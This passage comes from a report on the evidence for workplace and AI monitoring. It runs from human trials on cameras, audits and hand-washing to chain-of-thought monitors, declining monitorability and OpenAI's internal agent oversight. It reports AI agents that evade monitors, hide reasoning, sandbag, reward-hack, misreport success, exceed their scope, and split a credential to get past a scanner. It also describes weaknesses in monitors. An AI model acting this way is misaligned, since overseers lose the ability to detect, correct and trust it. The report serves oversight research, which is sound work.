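Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, combined 18 rigorous US studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Across all the reforms, force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower, but neither result was statistically significant. In the two trials where participation was voluntary, force and complaints fell by 31% on average, while the ten studies of mandatory reforms showed no clear effect. The difference between these two groups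 of studies was not statistically significant either. If the difference is real, monitoring works best on people who already want to improve, who may need it least.

Few trials have tested cameras in other occupations. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* is a protocol for a randomised trial that has no results yet.

### What happens when monitoring stops

Most of these trials lasted months, which is too short to show whether people get used to being watched. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) tracked hand-washing among more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals over more than three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Hospital staff in general follow hand-hygiene rules less than half the time, so there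 was plenty of room for improvement.

Hand-washing compliance rose after the hospitals began monitoring individual staff electronically, then gradually declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018), an article for doctors, reports that three years into the project compliance had returned to its first-month level. The researchers calculated that at that rate of decline it would take ten years to lose the whole gain.

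Several hospital units stopped monitoring individuals. Staats and colleagues expected hand-washing compliance in those units to fall somewhat, but it fell below its level before monitoring began. One explanation, favoured in KevinMD's account, is that monitoring had weakened the staff's own motivation to wash their hands. If so, an organisation that starts monitoring and later stops could end up worse off than one that never started. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because the units that stopped monitoring may have differed from the others in management or workload.

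By contrast, Bell's drivers kept their risky driving low after coaching ended, although for a much shorter time and with the cameras still in place. They had talked with a supervisor about what to do differently, and may have learned something from those talks that people can't learn from a sensor on a soap dispenser. Staats and colleagues conclude that managers cannot simply "monitor and forget".

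### An audit that was certain to come

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a trial in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were each about to build a road with government money. The chance of an inspection varied, but every village had to file a report of what it spent on materials and labour, and the total had to match the money it had received. Village officials also had to explain their spending at public meetings before they could collect the next instalment.

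None of this prevented large losses. After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten sample holes in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The accounts balanced because officials had overstated how much material and labour they had bought.

Before building began, Olken randomly chose groups of villages and told them that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The other villages had about a 4% chance of an audit. Missing spending on the main road was 27.7% in the villages with the ordinary chance of an audit and 19.2% in those that expected one. This difference of 8.5 percentage points was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the reduction was 9.1 points and statistically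 significant. One alternative analysis of the main road gives a smaller and less certain reduction of 4.8 points, partly because it effectively discards some areas.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the effect. Olken measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already had an interim audit did no better than those still waiting for their first. This is good evidence for deterrence, and it shows that it matters how likely people think an inspection is. Both groups of villages kept the same records.

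Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Olken argues that this was because an audit did not guarantee punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure such as missing receipts, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Embarrassment was the greater risk, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The audits had their largest effect in villages where the head faced an election within two years, and an estimated 6% of spending was missing there.

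The audits also led some officials to give favours that the auditors did not examine. More relatives of project officials got jobs on the road projects in the audited villages. Those relatives may have been trusted workers, but Olken thinks that giving jobs to relatives may have partly replaced another form of corruption.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance at the accounting meetings by about 40%, but the average reduction in missing money was small and statistically insignificant. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Olken suggests that villagers had a personal reason to check their own wages but could leave checking the amount of rock to others.

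### Why some trials found an effect

In the coaching, email and audit trials, individuals learned, or had good reason to expect, that someone with authority would examine what they had done. The Washington trial varied which officers wore cameras, but not whether anyone watched the footage. An officer could reasonably have believed that nobody would ever watch most of the 665 videos he uploaded each year.

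This explanation does not easily account for the drivers who had only the lights. They got immediate feedback about their own driving, but it made no detectable difference. One reason may be that their supervisors never received a summary of the warnings, so ignoring the light had no consequences. Another is that the lights responded to harsh manoeuvres, while many of the risks in the clips came from phones and missed stops. *The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System* likewise found no reduction in hazardous events among older drivers, but notes that several earlier studies of instant feedback had found improvements.

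People also differ in how easily they can change the outcome. A hospital employee can leave a record unopened, but a police officer's use of force depends partly on what the other person does. A real effect would also be easier to find in Olken's study than in the Washington one, because Olken's engineers could find missing gravel whatever the village reported, while the Washington researchers had to rely on officers' reports of their own force.

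These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the trials took place in different countries and occupations. Bell's and Jiang's trials are more informative than the others, since each compared different responses to the same kind of recording. Both support the view that acting on a record changes behaviour more than just keeping it. Neither trial had a group without recording, so they don't show how much recording achieves by itself.

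### From people to software

None of these trials involved automated decisions. Their results apply most directly to the people who build, run and review automated systems, because they too can learn from feedback and worry about being caught. At the lender in the earlier example, an engineer who hears the same evening that her change is causing wrong refusals could fix it before the next day's applications.

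Even here, Jiang's 95% reduction in repeat offenders is not an estimate of what logging would achieve for the lender. It measures the effect of a warning on people whom the hospital had already caught once. Those employees could stop breaking the rule as soon as they read the email, but the lender's engineer may not know that she has done anything wrong, and may need a week to find the fault. A warning helps her only if it contains enough evidence to trace the problem.

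A fixed scoring rule does not behave differently when it is recorded. The closest equivalent to coaching a person is for an engineer to correct the rule, and the correction then applies to every later application instead of fading like a hand-washing habit. AI models that behave differently when told about an observer need their own experiments, because trials on drivers or nurses can't show how those models will respond.

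Automation also changes how many people the records can deter. Suppose the lender once employed 40 loan officers, each of whom knew that a manager might read their files. If software now makes the same decisions under the supervision of three engineers, the log may be just as complete, but it gives 37 fewer people a reason to behave better. The lender would have to replace any deterrence it lost with checks on the software itself.

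## Experiments on the monitors and reviewers who read the records

Logging and monitoring only help if whoever reads the records can find the problems in them. A reader's detection rate is the share of harmful decisions they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless decisions they flag. Both rates are needed to judge a reader, because one who flags every decision detects all the harmful ones but also has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

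Researchers measure these rates by giving the reader records for which they already know the right answer. In most of the recent experiments below, the records come from AI agents and another AI model reads them.

### How one model scores another

The monitoring model receives all or part of a transcript and instructions about what to look for. It returns a suspicion score, and a program sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but causes more false alarms.

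*A False Average* (2026) shows how hard it can be to set the threshold. The study tested a monitor on coding agents, some of which passed their tests by cheating. For each agent, the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for its honest runs, which should have flagged about 5% of them. But nearly all the honest scores were between 0.0 and 0.1, so many runs tied with the threshold. This raised the false-alarm rate to 8% for the agents running on Claude Opus and DeepSeek, and to 26% for the one running on GPT-5.4.

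Monitors also differ in how often they raise false alarms. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) compared several on 193 records of reasoning that contained no errors. One monitor wrongly flagged two records, another flagged seven and a third flagged 163. The monitors were checking for faulty reasoning, not harm, so these figures don't apply directly to harmful decisions. The sample is also too small to show that even the best monitor would have a low enough false-alarm rate to be useful when harm is rare. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 193 records could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5% over a larger sample, which is 15 times the rate that overwhelmed the reviewers in the earlier example of a million decisions a day.

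False alarms matter less when they are easy to deal with. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful if the system can discard a flagged action and have the agent produce another. This would work better for a draft email than for a loan refusal, where somebody has to find out what the right decision was.

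### Reading the actions or the reasoning

A monitor can read what an agent did, the chain of thought it wrote beforehand, or both. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the chain of thought may contain evidence that the actions lack. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing down intermediate steps, so at least part of the reasoning has to appear in the text. On easier tasks, models often write down their plans even though they don't have to. The first reason is stronger, but it doesn't guarantee that the text includes all the relevant reasoning or that people will understand it.

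The early evidence was encouraging. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors did much better when they could read a model's chain of thought, a result Ghosh cites. Models that exploited flaws in their tests often wrote in the chain of thought that they planned to do so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

Reading the reasoning isn't always necessary, though. In *A False Average*, a monitor that saw only the agents' actions flagged 126 of 127 cheating runs. The cheats were simple shortcuts, visible in the commands, that needed little reasoning.

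A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its decision. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These are older models. Leaving out the hint also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

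In a more recent test that Exame reports, adding the reasoning made detection worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra read records in which an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, broke the rules of a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference. The difference can't be fully explained by AISI's warning that models from the same family may share blind spots, because the same monitor read both versions. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for the violations. An organisation could run the monitor both ways and investigate whatever either version flagged. In this test, that would have caught at least 81% of the violations, but the organisation would also have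 had to investigate the false alarms from both versions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a broader set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. Astra carries out a task, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests the researchers add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether it changed Astra's answer. In others they ask which steps Astra used to solve a problem, or whether its program cheats. The monitor sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with a separate grader's.

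OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), which is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless records that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful records and clears 80% of harmless ones would score 0.72, while one that flags everything would score zero. The drawback is that very different monitors can get the same score. A monitor that detects 72% of harmful records and never gives a false alarm would also score 0.72, but far fewer people would be needed to check its alerts.

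In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only the actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. The grader's answers aren't always right either. In one test, the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operation needed the user's consent, so some of the monitor's apparent misses were faults in the test.

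How much it helps a monitor to read an agent's reasoning therefore depends on what the monitor is trying to detect. The agent's actions show that it deleted a file, but if it does a task badly, only its reasoning can show whether it meant to. Sometimes the reasoning doesn't show this either.

### How training can spoil the record

A developer who finds harmful plans in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise them in training. The model would then avoid the penalty if it stopped misbehaving, or if it kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it. The penalty depends only on what the monitor flags, so it doesn't favour the first change over the second.

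Baker and colleagues saw the second change, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites their work as evidence that training against a monitor produces reasoning the monitor no longer catches. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found something similar when it penalised particular words in reasoning that a model needed for its task. The model changed its wording but kept solving the task by the same method. In both cases, the training also leaves less evidence for a person who reads the transcript later.

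OpenAI has committed to not training directly on the reasoning of its most advanced models, but AI companies have found such training hard to avoid. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an incident in which the programs that scored some OpenAI models in training could see the models' chains of thought. These programs scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation, affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time.

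OpenAI looked for damage and found that its monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees that the training is unlikely to have done much harm, but argues that the scores could have missed a subtle effect. If a model mentions a harmful goal in one run in a thousand, training could remove those mentions and leave the average score almost unchanged, even though they would have been the most valuable evidence in the record. The review tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress such statements.

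Training can also affect a model's reasoning even if no one scores it. Korbak and colleagues explain that rewarding final answers that look good may change the chain of thought, because the same parts of the model can produce both. Developers who keep their monitors out of training therefore still need to test whether the reasoning remains informative.

### Falling monitorability in 2026

Monitorability is how well monitors can catch a particular AI system misbehaving. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as writing it only in lower-case letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

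Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview also reported that Astra was less likely to break security and safety restrictions, so being harder to monitor doesn't mean that it did more harm.

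The system card reports that, among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures aren't directly comparable with the March ones, because reasoning is easier to control when it is short, but within the card the rate rose clearly from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Astra.

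Astra also depends less on written reasoning. AISI estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems that each model can solve 50% of the time without writing any reasoning, measured by how long a person would take to solve them. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the increase is real, it weakens the better of the two reasons for trusting a chain of thought, because a model can do more without writing anything down.

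On OpenAI's monitorability tests, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it read everything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from both models. The gap remained in two tests, including one of destructive actions.

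Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that part of this improvement isn't real. In one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at concealing a violation, and in others the monitor made more mistakes about the older model.

OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought in training. It doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning grew as training went on. In the March study, by contrast, further training had reduced this control in the model OpenAI followed most closely.

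Newer evidence supports this. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked several ordinary steps in building better models to lower monitorability. Models that predict text more accurately after their initial training are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and later training can increase their control over the reasoning they do write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, based on AISI's own pre-release testing.

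thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra does better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding detection by chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. The post adds that monitors reading both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### When researchers ask a model to misbehave

Serious misbehaviour is too rare to test monitors on it directly, so OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and removed the instruction from the record before the monitor read it. In one test, Astra had to attack a decoy system planted by the researchers. In two others, it had to underperform deliberately, on questions about dangerous knowledge in one and on programming tasks in the other. The table shows the share of misbehaviour that monitors detected.

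| Instruction to Astra | Monitor reads reasoning only | Monitor reads the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the decoy | 100% | 100% |
| Attack the decoy, with a notice that a monitor reads the reasoning | Well below 100% | 100% |
| Answer questions badly and avoid detection | Below 11% | Close to 0% |
| Program badly and avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column includes results from different monitors. For the questions and the programming, OpenAI used the first layer of its general monitoring system, which wasn't designed specifically to find underperformance. That may explain why it did no better with the full record than the specialised monitor did with the reasoning alone. The specialised monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers under the same instruction, so the low figure for Astra reflects a change in the model.

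The difference between the decoy and the questions matters for most automated decisions because an attack on a computer system leaves actions that are hard to explain innocently, while a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as one given by a model that didn't know the right answer. Similarly, the lender's refusals look like ordinary refusals of applicants who recently changed jobs. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed.

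The monitors did better on harder tasks. When Astra had to work secretly on mathematics problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, a monitor with the full record always detected the extra work. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and an organisation rarely knows so precisely what to look for.

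How quickly a monitor detects a problem also matters. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. That would have left plenty of time to respond, but OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident, so it knew what kind of attack it had missed.

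Tests in which a model is told to misbehave may not predict how monitors perform when a model misbehaves without instruction. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* notes that a flaw planted by researchers need not resemble the errors that models make on their own. A model that misbehaves without instruction might leave more or less evidence than Astra did.

### People who check software

Organisations often rely on a person to catch software errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 policies that call for this kind of check with research on how people use automated advice. He concludes that the vast majority of the evidence shows people can't perform these checks reliably.

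One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice when it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. Studies have found that the bias persists even after training and instructions to verify the system's output. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

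Automation bias also limits what people can add to a monitoring program. If a reviewer assumes that a record without an alert is harmless, she will miss everything the program misses, and her skill will help only to remove false alarms.

When people do override software, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. This alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong, since they may have had information that the algorithm lacked. Another finding was that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend.

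The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a check. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of the lender's decisions, ten of which are wrong, and reverses ten. If she picks the right ten, no errors remain. If she picks at random, she will on average correct one error and create nine, which leaves 18. Her override rate is 10% in both cases. Similarly, a doctor who dismisses 90% of automated warnings about prescriptions may be ignoring real dangers or rightly dismissing false alarms, and only a check of the dismissed warnings can show which. Yet some official guidance that Green reviews treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human check is not genuine, which gives staff a reason to disagree more often without helping them identify which decisions are wrong.

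Giving reviewers more information doesn't reliably help. In some of the experiments Green cites, explanations of an algorithm's recommendations led people to trust those recommendations more, even when they were wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes. A more detailed log may therefore not make its readers more accurate.

However, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, in the US, were able to override many of its errors. Green also deals mainly with people who decide as soon as the algorithm gives its advice. Someone who reads a log the next day may have more time and less pressure to agree, but still sees the software's answer before forming their own.

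Reading AI agents' transcripts seems no easier. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors had an AUROC of about 0.59. This means they would rate a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Do AI models behave differently when observed?

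Even a perfect reader can judge only the behaviour in the record. If a model behaves differently when there are signs that someone is watching, the record may not represent what it does at other times.

Ghosh's coding model cheated less when its instructions mentioned a reviewer or a recording. If that effect lasts in real use, it reduces harm whatever its cause. An organisation that monitors every run could then get the benefit in all of them by truthfully telling the model that it is monitored.

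In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its successful attacks when the researchers gave it a notice about the monitor. The test can't show whether a notice deters attacks, because the researchers told Astra to attack the decoy after finding that it rarely did so unprompted. In the test with questions about dangerous knowledge, a similar notice made no clear difference unless the researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, so the effect depends on the task.

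Models may also behave well only when they are being tested. OpenAI reports an evaluation by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's evaluations, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, so Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's real tendencies.

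In a simulation based on its own past coding tasks, OpenAI removed the runs in which a model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% in the full set, which suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, removing these runs doesn't fully rule out the effect of that awareness, because a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, especially if it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

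Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. Astra could behave the same way in a real environment if it mistook it for a simulation. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. Stating the rule clearly had a large effect, as in Ghosh's experiment. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs.

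Models appear to suspect a test much more often in tests than in real use. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for written signs of this suspicion in six models. These signs appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI analysed.

A gap of this size could badly distort an estimate of risk. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, the developer will measure misbehaviour in 2.8% of them. If it suspects one in only 10% of real runs, the true rate in use will be 9.1%, more than three times as high. The estimate would be wrong even if the developer's log of the tests were complete and its monitor caught every case.

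## Monitoring in use: AI laboratories and records required by law

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which records showed misbehaviour, so they could count the ones a monitor missed. Companies that monitor real work rarely know this. They can count the transcripts they checked and the alerts they sent, but not the harmful actions that nobody noticed. Most published evidence on monitoring at scale therefore measures monitoring activity, and any conclusions about harm are indirect.

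### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write, edit and run software on the company's own systems. In March 2026 the company described how it monitors these agents. A second AI model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads session transcripts, including the tool calls and the chain of thought, and sends the more serious cases to people. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), the monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and its review arrives about 30 minutes after a session ends.

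SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of transcripts in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that schemes coherently against the company.

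Monitoring on this scale is practical, since a thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. These numbers are much weaker evidence about harm. Even if the monitor read only ten million transcripts, it sent a moderate alert for just one in 10,000. A rate that low could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

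OpenAI's one piece of evidence against the second explanation is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that they hadn't. This is weak evidence because employees are likely to notice and report the most obvious misbehaviour, and a monitor can catch all of that while missing subtler cases. Its strength also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten cases, a monitor that misses about a quarter of such cases would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all ten.

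The alerts uncovered real misbehaviour. OpenAI found agents that had disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. A count of these attempts doesn't show how much damage they did or how much the monitoring prevented.

Counts like these also depend heavily on what the examiner looks for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. A rate of 2% is at least 200 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. The agents, tasks and definitions of severity differed, so the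 gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's monitor missed most of the misbehaviour in its own traffic, but it is a reason not to treat a low alert rate as a low rate of misbehaviour. This study also measured behaviour rather than harm, and a false claim of approval may not lead to harm.

### Reviews that arrive after the code

Because OpenAI's monitor reviews sessions only after they finish, it can interrupt only harm that takes longer than half an hour to happen. Anthropic also reviews its internal coding agents' sessions afterwards. According to Help Net Security, software filters these sessions in several layers, and people read roughly 30 summaries a week. At either company, a colleague may have approved code and merged it into the company's software before a warning about it arrives.

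Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied three methods from aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry to a generic AI developer, according to Help Net Security. They based this developer on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the analysis identifies ways monitoring could fail but not how often it does.

Monitoring can fail when a company introduces a new model that behaves differently from the old one, because the monitor keeps comparing it with the old model until someone updates the rules. It can also fail when human reviewers receive the agent's own explanation along with its code, because they tend to accept the explanation. This resembles automation bias, except that the reviewer defers to the agent under review rather than to the monitor.

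Other failures build up over months. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, reviewers start to judge what is normal by that work. If the agents consistently overlook the same kind of fault, their tests won't detect it either. Staff also remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. This reduces false alarms, but it can also remove rules meant to detect rare disasters that haven't happened yet.

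The analysis also found that the companies' public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but no role that can withdraw the approval. A company may well have assigned this authority privately. If it hasn't, nobody would have the authority to withdraw approval, even if a monitor detected a problem quickly and accurately.

### How much traffic the monitors cover

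OpenAI's figure of 99.9% applies only to its internal coding traffic, and later evidence showed that this limit matters. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

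The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different models, kinds of work and months. But an outsider who knew only the first would think that one transcript in 1,000 escaped the monitor, when for the most capable models the share could have been as high as one in four. The second figure is also an upper limit on coverage, because some traffic that is eligible for monitoring may not be examined.

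Even small gaps in monitoring matter if the riskiest work falls into them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active there. A company can therefore monitor nearly all of its routine programming while leaving unmonitored the tests in which it asks its models to attack computers.

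The outside researchers also tested whether an agent could switch the monitoring off or avoid it. They found several weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its recent actions. They did not show that any agent had done so. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards.

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave the company the right to remove sensitive information. They had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Their review is still better evidence than a company's description of its own monitoring, because they could read OpenAI's code and documents and had a reason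 to look for faults.

### The expanded system

OpenAI described the expanded system in October. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For those models, it also covers every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

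The system examines most traffic in stages, so that it uses the most computing power on the most suspicious cases. The first stage uses activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They are deliberately sensitive and raise many false alarms. In the second stage, another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, a third-stage agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI. The network records are a separate source, so they give some protection against a misleading transcript.

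NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the traffic that the probes clear. This is a good way to measure what a filter misses. Suppose the probes clear 100,000 transcripts in a day and the second stage examines 5,000 of them at random. If it finds three that the probes should have flagged, the probes probably missed about 60 that day. The estimate leaves out anything the second stage would also miss, so it doesn't measure how much the whole system misses.

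OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs on the most advanced models straight to the second stage, skipping the probes. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. It is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A check at the end of a turn is of little use when the turn lasts for hours.

The new system has had one publicised success outside a replay or simulation. During a training run in September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened security. This is rare evidence about response delay in real use, and it covers the response as well as the alert. But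 the 18 minutes only cover the time until a person began the review, and the model may have kept its access for longer. This is also a single incident that the monitors caught, and the delay is much longer for incidents they miss.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four ways the company tests its monitoring system: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors. The audits are the most useful for estimating how often the monitors miss problems in everyday use, because the other methods rely on attacks that someone has already seen or imagined.

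### A model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored it. Through this monitoring, the company found misbehavior that the tests before the model's release had not revealed, so it paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The competition's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when they reached the barrier that blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one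 and published its method.

OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. This did little harm because the secret was only a faster way to train a small model. If the model had published a customer's data, closing the entry just as quickly would have been too late to keep the data private.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's program contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model stated in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

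A monitor that checks each action separately could approve every step of such a plan. OpenAI therefore built one that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The missed actions included trying to connect to other employees' computing resources without a good reason and issuing a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop. That command failed only because it timed out, and its severity would have depended on what else was running.

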